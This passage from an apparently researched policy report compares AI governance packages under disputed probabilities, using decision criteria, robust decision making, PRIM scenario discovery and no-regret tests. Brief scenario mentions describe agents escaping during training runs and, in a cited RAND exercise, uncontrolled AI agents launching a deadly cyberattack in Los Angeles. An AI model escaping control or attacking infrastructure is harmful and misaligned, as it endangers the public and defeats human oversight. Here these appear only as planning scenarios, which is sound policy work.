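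Resilience is also expensive because defenders have so much to protect. Spending $2 million on each of 1,000 hospitals would cost $2 billion, and power stations would be no safer. The public pays most of the cost, even when a company's carelessness caused the danger. Some of the spending would be worthwhile even without advanced AI, since hospitals already face cyberattacks, but that may not be true of every measure.

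### Verdicts in the four scenarios

The verdicts below assume adequate money and staff. A lever counts as working if it would noticeably reduce severe harm, so one that finds a developer but can't make its system safer counts as only partly working.

| Lever | Scaled language models | RL-heavy agents | Low-compute brain-like AI | High-compute brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company rule without a compute test | **Works for leading developers.** It covers internal use, but has little effect on published weights. | **Works for leading developers.** It may miss small firms that adapt other companies' models. | **Mostly fails.** It covers projects inside large companies and misses small groups. | **Partly works.** It covers the companies, but nobody knows what to require of them. |
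| Audits and whistleblower protection | **Partly work.** They reveal broken promises, including promises that were too weak. | **Partly work.** Auditors need access to training environments and scorers. | **Fail.** Small groups have no auditor and few likely whistleblowers. | **Partly work.** Staff can warn of a change in method, but auditors have no standard for safe goals. |
| Safety cases for training runs | **Partly work.** They help most with internal use, since pretraining itself has little contact with the outside world. | **Work if reviewers are independent.** They cover runs in which agents could escape. | **Fail.** Groups can train in secret. | **Partly work.** They cover continual learning, but nobody knows what evidence is enough. |
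| Incident reports, liability and rules on agents | **Partly work.** Officials can learn from small failures if the law counts them. | **Partly work.** Identification helps to trace agents, and criminals will try to evade it. | **Mostly fail.** Developers may be unknown or unable to pay, though services can still refuse unidentified agents. | **Partly work.** They help only if small failures come before a catastrophe. |
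| Societal resilience | **Partly works.** It limits harm by known routes, including harm done with published weights. | **Partly works.** Fast attacks leave less time to respond. | **Partly works.** It doesn't depend on finding the developer, but a very capable system could overwhelm it. | **Partly works.** It has the same limits, with more time to prepare if officials notice the system early. |

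## Comparing policies when probabilities are disputed

A cabinet has to choose a whole package of policies, and it can't do that from verdicts such as "partly works". An analyst can instead score each package in each scenario and apply a decision criterion, which is a rule for choosing a package based on the scores. People who agree on the scores can still disagree about the criterion, which often determines which package is chosen.

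The scores below are invented. They run from 0 (no improvement on current law) to 100 (the best possible result).

| Package | Scaled language models | RL-heavy agents | Low-compute brain-like AI | High-compute brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute rule | 90 | 55 | 5 | 80 |
| Company rule | 75 | 75 | 20 | 65 |
| Preparedness programme | 40 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| Mixed package | 72 | 65 | 35 | 65 |

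The scores roughly follow the verdicts on individual levers. For example, the compute rule scores 5 in the low-compute scenario because officials can't find the developers. Each score combines all four measures of success from the worksheet, so a real study would need a separate table for each set of values that people in the debate hold.

### Four criteria and their results

Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the score of package *a* in scenario *s*, *p*(*s*) the probability of that scenario, and *b*(*s*) the best score that any package on the list gets in it.

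| Criterion | Calculate for each package | Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The sum of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) over all scenarios | The largest |
| Maximin (best worst case) | The lowest *u*(*a*, *s*) in any scenario | The largest |
| Minimax regret | The highest *b*(*s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*) in any scenario | The smallest |
| Satisficing | The number of scenarios in which *u*(*a*, *s*) is at least a set standard *t* | The largest |

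Only expected value needs probabilities. Suppose a minister gives scaled language models a 70 per cent chance and the other three scenarios 10 per cent each. The compute rule then has an expected value of 77 (63 + 5.5 + 0.5 + 8), compared with 68.5 for the company rule, 66.9 for the mixed package and 40.5 for the preparedness programme, so she should choose the compute rule.

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950, ranks packages only by their worst scores. These are 5 for the compute rule, 20 for the company rule, 40 for preparedness and 35 for the mixed package. Preparedness therefore ranks first, although it has the lowest score in every scenario but one.

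Leonard Savage, another statistician, introduced minimax regret a year later. A package's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the score of the best available package there. If AI continues to consist of scaled language models, the best score is 90 and the mixed package scores 72, so its regret is 18.

| Package | Scaled language models | RL-heavy agents | Low-compute brain-like AI | High-compute brain-like AI | Largest regret |
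|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute rule | 0 | 20 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Company rule | 15 | 0 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Preparedness programme | 50 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Mixed package | 18 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 18 |

The mixed package wins by only two points. If its score for scaled language models were 69 instead of 72, its largest regret would be 21 and the company rule would win. Nobody can score a policy that accurately, so a cabinet should treat this result as close to a tie.

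Satisficing comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people often look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. The choice depends on what counts as good enough.

| Standard | Compute rule | Company rule | Preparedness programme | Mixed package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 scenarios | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 60 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Preparedness ties for first at a standard of 30 but fails in every scenario once the standard passes 45. The mixed package ranks first or ties for first at all three standards. It would fall behind at a standard of 70, because it reaches 70 in only one scenario, while the compute rule and the company rule each do so in two.

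### How much the probabilities matter

The earlier choice between inspecting data centres and hardening public services turned on a single probability, and the same calculation works here. Consider only scaled language models and low-compute brain-like AI, and let *p* be the chance of scaled language models. The compute rule beats the mixed package if:

90*p* + 5(1 − *p*) > 72*p* + 35(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to 18*p* > 30(1 − *p*), so *p* has to be above 62.5 per cent. The threshold is higher than 50 per cent because the compute rule loses more if low-compute brain-like AI arrives (30 points) than it gains if scaled language models continue (18 points).

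When all four scenarios are included, the compute rule scores higher than the mixed package if 18 times the probability of scaled language models plus 15 times the probability of high-compute brain-like AI exceeds 10 times the probability of RL-heavy agents plus 30 times the probability of low-compute brain-like AI. A minister can use her own probabilities here. If she gives scaled language models 40 per cent and the others 20 per cent each, the compute rule still scores higher, at 64 against 61.8. If she gives all four the same probability, the mixed package scores 59.25, the company rule 58.75 and the compute rule 57.5.

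### Why the criteria disagree

Water planners have compared these criteria on real problems with far more options. In *Robustness Metrics* (2018), McPhail, Maier and colleagues applied maximin, minimax regret and nine other measures to three cases. The Adelaide case had 72 plans for the city's water supply and 125 scenarios of climate and demand. There, maximin and minimax regret ranked only 46 per cent of pairs of plans in the same order, slightly less than the 50 per cent expected by chance. In the other two cases, a lake in Italy and a model of a Dutch river, the two criteria agreed on 89 to 98 per cent of pairs.

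McPhail and colleagues explain the difference partly by how consistently one plan outperforms another. The criterion hardly matters if plan A beats plan B in every scenario, but if each plan is better in some scenarios, the ranking depends heavily on which scenarios the criterion counts and whether it uses a plan's own score or its gap from the best plan. The four AI packages fit the second case. For example, the compute rule beats preparedness in three scenarios and loses by 35 points in the fourth. Maximin and minimax regret put only three of the six pairs of packages in the same order.

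Herman and colleagues found that such disagreements can change what gets built. In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), they studied the regional water system shared by the cities of North Carolina's Research Triangle. They selected substantially different plans depending on how they defined robustness and on other choices about method.

An analyst who reports only one criterion can therefore favour a package without changing any scores. They can justify the preparedness programme by calling maximin prudent, or the compute rule by calling expected value rational. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which compared five measures of robustness on European energy policy, advises analysts to use several. If the results conflict, ministers at least learn that they have to decide how cautious to be.

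### How an unwanted option can change the choice

Minimax regret has a well-known defect: adding a package that nobody would choose can change which of the other packages wins.

Suppose an official proposes a fifth package, a strict rule on the environments and scorers used in reinforcement learning. It scores 95 for RL-heavy agents, 5 for low-compute brain-like AI, and 20 in each of the other two scenarios. None of the four criteria selects it. Its expected value at the minister's original probabilities is 26, its worst score is 5, and it meets each of the three standards in only one scenario. But it raises the best score for RL-heavy agents from 75 to 95, which adds 20 points to every other package's regret in that scenario.

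| Package | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Compute rule | 35 | 40 |
| Company rule | 20 | 20 |
| Preparedness programme | 50 | 50 |
| Mixed package | 18 | 30 |
| RL-specific rule | Not on the list | 70 |

The company rule now wins, even though its scores and the mixed package's scores have not changed. This violates a principle economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Expected value and maximin satisfy the principle, because under both methods a package's rating depends only on its own scores.

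One defence of the change is that the new rule would let a government do much better against RL-heavy agents than anyone had thought possible, so choosing the mixed package now means missing a larger opportunity. A minister who has to explain her choice afterwards may reasonably care about that. But it's hard to see why this should favour the company rule, which also misses most of that opportunity, scoring 75 against the new rule's 95.

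The defect also lets people manipulate the result. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, proved that if an option is the single best in even one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitably designed option. A supporter of preparedness could do this by proposing a scheme to find every small group building brain-like AI, even though the scheme probably couldn't work. Suppose the scheme is scored at 100 in the low-compute scenario and 5 everywhere else. Preparedness would then win, because its largest regret would be 60, compared with 65 for the mixed package and at least 80 for the compute and company rules.

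This trick works only if the added option has the best score in at least one scenario, because otherwise the regrets don't change. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that adding an option which is worse than an existing one in every scenario therefore can't affect a minimax-regret choice. Analysts can guard against the trick by checking which package has the best score in each scenario and whether a government could carry it out. Anderson and Zachary also consider measuring regret from the median option instead of the best one, which makes a single extreme proposal less influential. This only partly helps in the running example, where the mixed package wins before the RL-specific rule is added but ties with the company rule afterwards.

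### Do these criteria hide probabilities?

People who favour expected value argue that the other criteria don't avoid probabilities. Someone has to decide which scenarios to include, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

The running example supports them. If the government drops low-compute brain-like AI because it seems far-fetched, the company rule's largest regret falls from 20 to 15 while the mixed package's stays at 18, so the company rule wins under minimax regret. Under maximin, preparedness falls from first place to last, and the company rule and the mixed package tie at 65. Ministers who hoped to avoid arguing about how likely brain-like AI is would still have that argument when deciding whether to include it.

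Choosing a package can also imply odds that its supporters would reject. Preparedness has the highest expected value only if low-compute brain-like AI is more than 80 per cent likely, and few people who choose preparedness under maximin would claim to believe that.

Savage provided the best-known theoretical support for this objection. In 1954 he set out conditions that a rational person's choices should satisfy, and proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximising expected utility (a measure of value that can allow for aversion to risk) under some set of probabilities. Minimax regret, his own earlier proposal, breaks at least one of these conditions. Anderson and Zachary show that, with three or more options, any continuous rule based on regret that ignores irrelevant alternatives is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Anyone who wants to use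 regret without probabilities therefore has to accept that an option they would not choose can affect which of the others they choose.

One reply from defenders of the other criteria is that some of these proofs assume more than a planner has. Savage's proof requires infinitely many scenarios, and many later ones require the planner to rank lotteries between actions, such as a 50% chance of enacting each of two laws.

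Another reply is that a maximin or minimax-regret choice sometimes matches no probabilities at all. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, three options have these costs:

| Option | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Z | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Policy X has the lowest worst-case cost, so a rule that minimises worst-case cost selects it. But whatever the probabilities of the scenarios, either Y or Z has a lower expected cost than X. X has a lower expected cost than Z only if scenario A is at least 75 per cent likely, and in that case Y's expected cost is at most 1.25 while X's is at least 3.75.

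So the choice doesn't always conceal a forecast. But this is an awkward defence, because a government that tossed a coin between Y and Z would face average costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 in the three scenarios, each lower than X's. If it could carry out half of each policy at half the cost, it wouldn't need the coin. A supporter of expected value would say that it is a mistake to use a criterion that selects X.

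The more persuasive reply is that people can agree to list a scenario while disagreeing about its probability, as in assumption-based planning. They can also split low-compute brain-like AI into four similar scenarios without changing the result under maximin or minimax regret, because the worst score and largest regret stay the same. Splitting a scenario can change the result when all scenarios are given equal probabilities. If the government split scaled language models into four scenarios with identical scores and weighted all seven equally, the compute rule would beat the mixed package 71.4 to 64.7 instead of losing to it.

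Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes a related argument about climate policy. Dozens of research groups run climate models, and past data can't show which model is best. Researchers usually combine the models' results into one projection, partly because they think policymakers want a single answer. In earlier work, Manski and two colleagues instead treated each credible model as possibly correct and used minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Their method doesn't require anyone to claim that one model is right, but it still depends on which models count as credible.

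### Using the probabilities people do share

Ministers who can't agree on exact probabilities may still agree on limits on them. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes hybrid criteria for such cases. One is to calculate each option's lowest expected value across all the probabilities people consider acceptable, then choose the option whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose the cabinet agrees only that low-compute brain-like AI is at most 20 per cent likely. The mixed package's expected value is lowest when that scenario has a probability of 20 per cent and the other 80 per cent falls on scenarios where the package scores 65. That gives 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 65, or 59. The lowest expected value is 56 for the company rule, 45 for the compute rule and 40 for preparedness. The mixed package therefore ranks first, whereas preparedness ranked first under ordinary maximin.

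The mixed package would still win under this criterion if the cabinet accepted a limit far above 20 per cent, as long as it was below about 83 per cent. Even ministers who are very worried about brain-like AI could probably accept such a limit.

The regret-based version is less helpful. If the cabinet calculates each package's largest average regret, the company rule has the lowest figure for any limit below 60 per cent. At a limit of 20 per cent, its figure is 16, against 18 for the mixed package. So partial agreement is enough to rule out preparedness here, but not to choose between the company rule and the mixed package.

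### Which criterion suits which public decision

Expected value works best for comparing policies when a government makes similar decisions many times and has good records, as when it decides how often to inspect ordinary data centres for fire safety. Bad luck in one case tends to balance good luck in another. Expected value also works for a single decision if everyone's probabilities lead to the same choice.

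Maximin suits decisions in which one outcome would be so bad that no gain elsewhere could make up for it, such as McPhail and colleagues' example of a city running out of water. But it suits them only if the choice of policy makes a real difference in that worst case. Suppose the government added a fifth scenario in which superintelligence arrives in secret, and the company rule scored 3 while the others scored 2. Maximin would favour the company rule because of a one-point difference in a scenario where every package fails. Minimax regret would still favour the mixed package, because no package's regret in the new scenario would exceed 1.

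Maximin can also make change impossible. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well off people are under the current policy, but knows only what share of them would prefer a new one. Suppose everyone's present welfare is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 99 per cent prefer the new policy. In the worst case, the 99 per cent gain almost nothing and the other 1 per cent fall to zero, so average welfare drops to about 0.495. A planner using maximin would therefore keep the current policy, while one using minimax regret would switch if more than half preferred the new one. Almost any new AI law could conceivably make things worse, so a legislature that applied maximin strictly might never pass one.

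Minimax regret suits long-lived investments that a government has to justify to people with different expectations. Britain's National Grid has used it in its yearly review of which electricity network projects to start. Anderson and Zachary note that a clear procedure without probabilities can help public bodies avoid accusations of favouritism when their decisions affect individual firms. To test how much performance it sacrifices, they repeatedly drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.3286 with minimax regret and 0.3429 when minimising the worst cost. Someone who knew the scenarios were equally likely could have achieved 0.325, so the average cost with minimax regret was only about 1% higher. That is encouraging, but the test had no rare catastrophes and no one trying to influence the list of options. A government should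 settle that list and check each proposal before anyone calculates regret.

Satisficing suits duties with a natural minimum, such as keeping emergency hospitals open during a cyberattack. Herman and colleagues recommend it for their water case, with a separate standard for each thing that matters to the people affected. An AI policy might have to prevent a set amount of severe harm, stay within a budget, and keep customer records out of officials' hands. But someone who has already seen the scores can choose a standard that their preferred package just meets. A legislature can prevent this by fixing the standards before analysts score the packages.

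Whichever criterion a government uses, applying it to one measure at a time can give a different answer from applying it to a whole package. Anderson and Zachary show this with two projects, which could be the safety measures of two ministries. Each measure wastes 3 if it is unnecessary, and leaving it out costs 4 if it is needed. Both are needed in the same scenario. A ministry that minimises its own worst cost will adopt its measure, because 3 is less than 4. If both ministries do so, the government could waste 6. A cabinet considering both measures together would adopt only one, because its worst cost would then be 4. Expected value avoids this inconsistency when the cost of a package is the sum of the costs of its measures, but under maximin or minimax regret the cabinet has to compare complete packages.

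## Searching many simulated futures for the conditions in which a policy fails

The four hand-written scenarios leave out most possible combinations, such as a brain-like system that only one company knows how to build. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts fill such gaps by having a computer generate thousands of futures.

### The procedure

1. Propose a policy and decide what will count as failure.
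2. Build a simple model that turns a set of assumptions into a result.
3. Run it over thousands of combinations of assumptions.
4. Find the runs in which the policy fails.
5. Describe most of those failures in two or three conditions.
6. Revise the policy to deal with them, and start again.

To test the compute rule, an analyst could build a model around the rough formula for pre-release testing and count the rule as failing if it avoids less than a fifth of the harm. The uncertain inputs, from the X list on the XLRM worksheet, might be the compute a dangerous system needs, the number of organisations able to build one, the warning time, the chance that testers detect the danger, and how much systems learn after release. The model also needs rules connecting these inputs to the formula. For instance, coverage might drop if dangerous systems need less compute than the threshold, unless so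 few organisations can build them that officials can name each one.

Trying every combination of input values soon becomes impractical. With ten values per input, five inputs require 100,000 runs and 30 inputs require 10³⁰. Analysts therefore take a sample, often by Latin hypercube sampling, which *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) recommends for its efficiency. To get 1,000 futures, the computer divides each input's range into 1,000 equal slices, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of different inputs at random, so the sample covers every part of every range.

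### Why a model that can't predict can still help

In 1993 Steven Bankes of RAND distinguished two ways of using a computer model. A consolidative model combines the known facts about a system, and people can use it to predict once they have checked it against reality. People use an exploratory model to work out what would follow from many sets of assumptions, without treating any one set as correct. Exploratory modelling suits cases where nobody can check the model in advance, such as AI development in the 2030s.

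An exploratory model supports only conditional statements, such as "the compute rule usually fails if dangerous systems need little compute and many groups can build them", whereas a predictive model might give the rule a 20 per cent chance of failing. According to *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026), exploratory modelling is useful because the whole set of runs shows when strategies succeed or fail, not because any one run is accurate.

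Exploratory models are better at finding a policy's faults than at showing that it will work. One plausible future in which the policy fails is enough to refute the claim that it always works, but the policy may still fail in the real future even if it succeeds in all 1,000 simulated ones.

### Finding the box

Suppose the compute rule fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. A minister can't learn much from a list of 200 failures, so the analyst needs a short description that fits most of them. Finding that description is called scenario discovery, and the most common tool for it is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM).

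PRIM looks for a "box", a set of limits on a few of the inputs. The first box contains every future. The algorithm then tries cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5 per cent of the remaining futures, from the top or bottom of each input's range. It makes whichever cut leaves the box with the highest proportion of failures, then repeats. The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor choice does little damage.

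Two measures describe how good a box is:

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures

density = failures in the box ÷ all futures in the box

The table shows four of the boxes that PRIM might produce along the way. All the figures are invented.

| Conditions | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Little compute needed | 420 | 180 | 90% | 43% |
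| Little compute needed and many capable actors | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| The same, with less than two months' warning | 90 | 84 | 42% | 93% |

The analyst chooses among these boxes. The third is a sensible choice because it has only two conditions, and its 180 futures include 150 of the 200 in which the policy fails. Adding the condition on warning time raises density a little but leaves out more than half of the failures.

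The chosen box misses 50 failures, which are scattered among the other 820 futures. The analyst can set aside the futures in the box and run PRIM again on the rest, though there may be no second pattern. The analyst can also check the box on a fresh sample of 1,000 futures. If its density drops sharply, the pattern was probably a coincidence.

### What a policymaker learns from the box

The rule fails mainly when the two conditions occur together. In 240 of the simulated futures, dangerous systems need little compute but few actors can build them, and the rule fails in only 30 of these, or about 13 per cent. With so few developers, officials can still identify them. A minister who had worried only about falling compute requirements therefore has a reason to ask how quickly knowledge of the method would spread, and whether the government could slow it.

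An input missing from the box made little difference to whether the rule failed, at least within the ranges the analyst tried. If continual learning is missing, that would fit the earlier conclusion that compute rules fail for any system that needs little computing power, whether or not it is brain-like.

The box also simplifies arguments about probability. Let *q* be the chance that the real future falls inside it. If all the futures inside the box are equally likely, and so are all those outside it, the chance that the rule fails is about:

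0.83*q* + 0.06(1 − *q*)

A cabinet willing to accept a 10 per cent chance of failure could keep the rule unchanged only if *q* were below about 5 per cent, so a minister who puts *q* at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 40 per cent should both want to change the rule.

Suppose ministers add a small preparedness programme and the analyst runs the same 1,000 futures again. Failures inside the box might fall from 150 to 50. Outside it, the programme might prevent 20 failures but cause 10 new ones, because it moves some staff from testing models to protecting hospitals. The total would then fall from 200 to 90, and the analyst would run PRIM on those 90 to find the revised policy's main weakness. The work stops when ministers can accept the remaining failures or can't afford to prevent them.

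### A study of carbon taxes and subsidies

Around 2000, Robalino and Lempert used an early form of RDM to study whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as tax carbon. They compared four policies: a tax, a subsidy, both, and neither. In their model, producers chose between energy technologies and learned about new ones from each other. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, including how cautious producers were and how much damage climate change would do.

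Robalino and Lempert required every simulated future to reproduce the economic growth and energy use of the previous 50 years. They then used a search algorithm to pick a varied set of 1,611 futures. Emissions for the middle of the twenty-first century still differed by up to a factor of ten across the set.

The tax alone and the combined policy consistently did better than the other two. To choose between them, the researchers compared each policy's regret, measured in lost economic output, across the five inputs most closely related to emissions. The combined policy did better except where new technology spread easily and climate damage was small, and there the tax alone did only slightly better.

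Those comparisons had covered only a few of the 30 inputs, so Robalino and Lempert used a second search algorithm to look for futures that contradicted their conclusion. It found no plausible ones. This is good evidence that the conclusion holds within their model, but the search couldn't test anything the model left out, such as whether later legislatures would keep the policy.

### How far researchers have done this for AI

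Max Reddel introduced these methods to people working on AI risk and related problems in *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post based on a 2022 talk. In a later post he outlined how to apply them to AI governance. Analysts would simulate how governments, companies and users interact, use an algorithm to search for promising combinations of policies, and test those combinations in tens of thousands of futures. He called his sketch of the model rough and preliminary. A project proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 described a similar plan, which would be offered as software or a consultancy. Its author had not yet seen any computational exploratory modelling in AI governance.

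That overlooks at least one study, although it concerns the economy rather than dangerous systems. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) used RDM to compare 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of futures. Sytsma distinguished "horizontal" automation, in which machines take over work that people do, from "vertical" automation, which improves processes that machines already carry out. All the best packages strongly encouraged vertical automation, whichever goal Sytsma used to rank them. Whether governments should also strongly encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard new tasks were to automate and how fast automation spread by itself. People can use those two conditions, like the limits of a PRIM box, to identify which facts to argue about.

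On catastrophic risk, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds a failure condition with algebra. Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so Gan asks how productive it must be for the regulator to keep both promises:

- Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
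- At the productivity Gan takes as a starting point, this needs at least 17.2 months, even if the developer uses all its computing power for safety research.
- Development can last at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay.

Since 17.2 ÷ 30 is about 0.57, no policy can keep both promises if the productivity of safety research is below about 57 per cent of Gan's starting value. This calculation varies one unknown and holds most of the others fixed, whereas an RDM study would vary them together.

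Other simulations of AI policy each carry out part of the procedure. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) ran a simulated market for language models 100 times under each policy, with 2,000 simulated users in each run. Repeated runs show how much a result depends on chance, but RDM also requires analysts to vary the assumptions behind the model. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used a search algorithm to find promising combinations of policies for countering political manipulation, unemployment and sensational media. It varied the weight given to cost, harm and public opinion, which helps when people disagree about values. None of these studies tests anything like the four packages against different AI paradigms.

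### Objections to modelling AI this way

Nobody has a very reliable model of AI development. Robalino and Lempert could reject any set of assumptions that failed to reproduce 50 years of data. AI modellers have a much shorter record, and developers changed their methods partway through it by turning to reasoning models. A model of AI development fitted to data from before 2024 could match that data well and still be wrong about the years since.

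Defenders of RDM reply that it aims to expose a policy's weak points, which people can check without trusting the model. In the invented case, anyone can understand that the compute rule fails because the developers fall below the threshold and officials don't know who they are. If nobody can explain why a policy fails in a particular box, the fault may lie in the model. This is a good reason to take the failures an analyst finds seriously, but it doesn't support a claim that a policy is safe because it succeeded in 95 per cent of runs.

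Such percentages also depend heavily on the ranges the modeller chose. The compute rule failed in 20 per cent of futures when 18 per cent of the sample lay inside the box. It would have failed in about 45 per cent if the ranges had put half the sample there. If the modeller had assumed that dangerous systems always need a lot of compute, the rule would have failed in about 3 per cent, and PRIM could not have found the box. Analysts should therefore publish their ranges and let a policy's critics widen them.

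Gan's figures show how much can depend on such choices. The 18 months of full-speed development and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during that period are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, uses the same two figures and describes them as illustrative. If the two papers reach similar conclusions, they don't independently confirm each other.

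The same problem would arise if many think tanks adopted one model, as the LessWrong proposal acknowledges. Suppose three think tanks each have a 20 per cent chance of overlooking a danger. If they work independently, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If they all rely on one model that has a 20 per cent chance of leaving the danger out, the chance that all three overlook it is 20 per cent. The author thinks the benefits outweigh this risk and suggests that think tanks coordinate to reduce it. Using several models built by people who disagree would address the risk more directly, and RAND presents such "model pluralism" as a central feature of decision making under deep uncertainty.

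Paradigms that nobody has imagined are harder to cover. Describing systems by their properties, as the four scenarios do, covers some of them. But if what matters about the next paradigm is a property missing from the model's inputs, more runs won't reveal it. Exercises with people sometimes reveal such a property, because players can do things the organisers never considered. Girven describes 52 sessions in which policymakers, researchers and company staff responded to one of nine crises involving artificial general intelligence. Fifty-two games can't cover many combinations of assumptions, but modellers can use them to get ideas about what a model should include.

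### When a hand-made table is enough

The four-column table of verdicts showed the compute rule's main weakness without any simulation. A table like that is enough when there are few policies and few important uncertainties, and when people can work out each result by reasoning. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* takes this approach to American public finances, using long-term scenarios that combine faster growth, greater inequality and job losses.

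Sometimes a single scenario is enough to show where a policy fails. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better, and claims that many proposals run into trouble at this step. As with other scenarios, a proposal's opponents should write one too.

Simulation is more useful when measures interact or when companies and governments respond to one another. It also helps when people agree that a policy could fail but dispute where failure begins. A table can show that the compute rule works with five developers and fails with 500, but it takes many simulation runs to find out whether the rule starts to fail at 20 or 200.

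Building a suitable model is often too expensive for the people who need one, and may take longer than a government has. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that if the shortest credible forecasts are right, many of the preparations it describes may not be ready in time. A ministry short of time could start with a table, then use a rough formula in a spreadsheet to test the disputed numbers. It could pay for a full simulation only if the choice between policy packages still depends on how several uncertainties combine.

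## Finding measures worth taking in every scenario

Some measures may be worth taking whatever kind of AI comes next. A government could adopt these before its ministers agree on probabilities or pay for a simulation. Policy papers on AI often recommend such "no-regret" measures, but few explain what would disqualify one.

### A strict definition

A no-regret measure has benefits greater than its costs in every scenario considered, compared with doing nothing. If *B*(*s*) is its benefit in scenario *s* and *C*(*s*) is its cost there, the condition is:

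*B*(*s*) − *C*(*s*) > 0 for every *s*

A low-regret measure has a small net loss in its worst scenario. Suppose a measure has a net gain of 30 in each of three scenarios. It is no-regret if it gains 2 in the fourth, and low-regret if it loses 2 there. If it loses 40, adopting it is a bet that the fourth scenario won't happen.

The no-regret test compares each package with current law, while minimax regret compares it with the best package available. The preparedness programme passes the no-regret test because it improves on current law by at least 40 points in every scenario, but its largest regret is 50. All four packages pass, even the compute rule, which scores only 5 for low-compute brain-like AI, so the test is no help in choosing between them. An analyst looking for no-regret measures would also have to allow negative scores, because the scores here started at zero and couldn't show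 that a package made things worse.

A popular measure isn't necessarily worth taking in every scenario. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* recommends bringing more AI expertise into the federal government, and CNAS (2025) likewise recommends that officials get better at detecting and analysing AI risks. Agreement between think tanks makes a law easier to pass, but people can agree on a measure because they expect someone else to pay for it.

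The term "no regrets" was already common in climate policy by the early 1990s. The IPCC's 1995 assessment applied it to measures whose benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner local air, at least covered their cost without counting the benefit of slowing climate change. Some economists doubted that many such measures existed, asking why people hadn't already insulated their buildings if insulation paid for itself. Sometimes there was a good answer, for example that the landlord would pay for the work and the tenant would get the savings. In other cases the measure had costs that the analysts had missed. If an AI measure supposedly pays for itself, it is likewise worth asking why people haven't already adopted it.

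The climate definition also shows that the running example is incomplete, because AI becomes dangerous in all four scenarios. To find measures that are worthwhile whether or not AI becomes dangerous, an analyst has to add a fifth scenario in which it never does.

### A test in four steps

1. Name what the same money, staff and political attention would otherwise achieve.
2. Look for a scenario in which the measure does harm.
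3. Check whether it depends on another measure. If it does, test the two together and count both costs.
4. Check whether someone could abuse it, and whether it closes off later choices.

The first step is needed because a measure can be better than nothing and still be a poor use of money. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose $80 million a year for a system to detect new pathogens early and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. A government that could afford only one would have to compare them, even if both passed the other three steps.

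Political attention may be scarcer than money. If a legislature has time for only one AI bill this year, a harmless but minor bill could displace an important one.

### What recent documents recommend

In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists gathered about 80 people at the US Capitol to discuss AGI, including what "no-regrets" actions the government could take. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) followed with six policy options.

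RAND has used the term in its "Day After" exercises, in which participants play senior officials in an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such exercise. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls.

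| Source | What makes a measure suitable | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | It improves preparedness without needing a confident forecast. | Definitions and warning signs based on what AI can do; government testing; war games and contingency plans; information-sharing with developers; a coordination centre; work with allies |
| Smith and colleagues | It makes sense whoever launched the attack. | Stronger cyber defences; isolating data centres that may be compromised; plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles |
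| Fist and colleagues | It is cheap or clearly useful even if the risk never arrives, and it meets four other criteria. | 23 recommendations on transparency, government capacity, risk management, verification, resilience, competition with China, and diplomacy |

Neither of the first two standards is strict. A measure can be useful without a forecast and still cost too much. The Federation of American Scientists did not compare costs with benefits, and of its six options, it singled out only planning and war games as a possible no-regrets investment.

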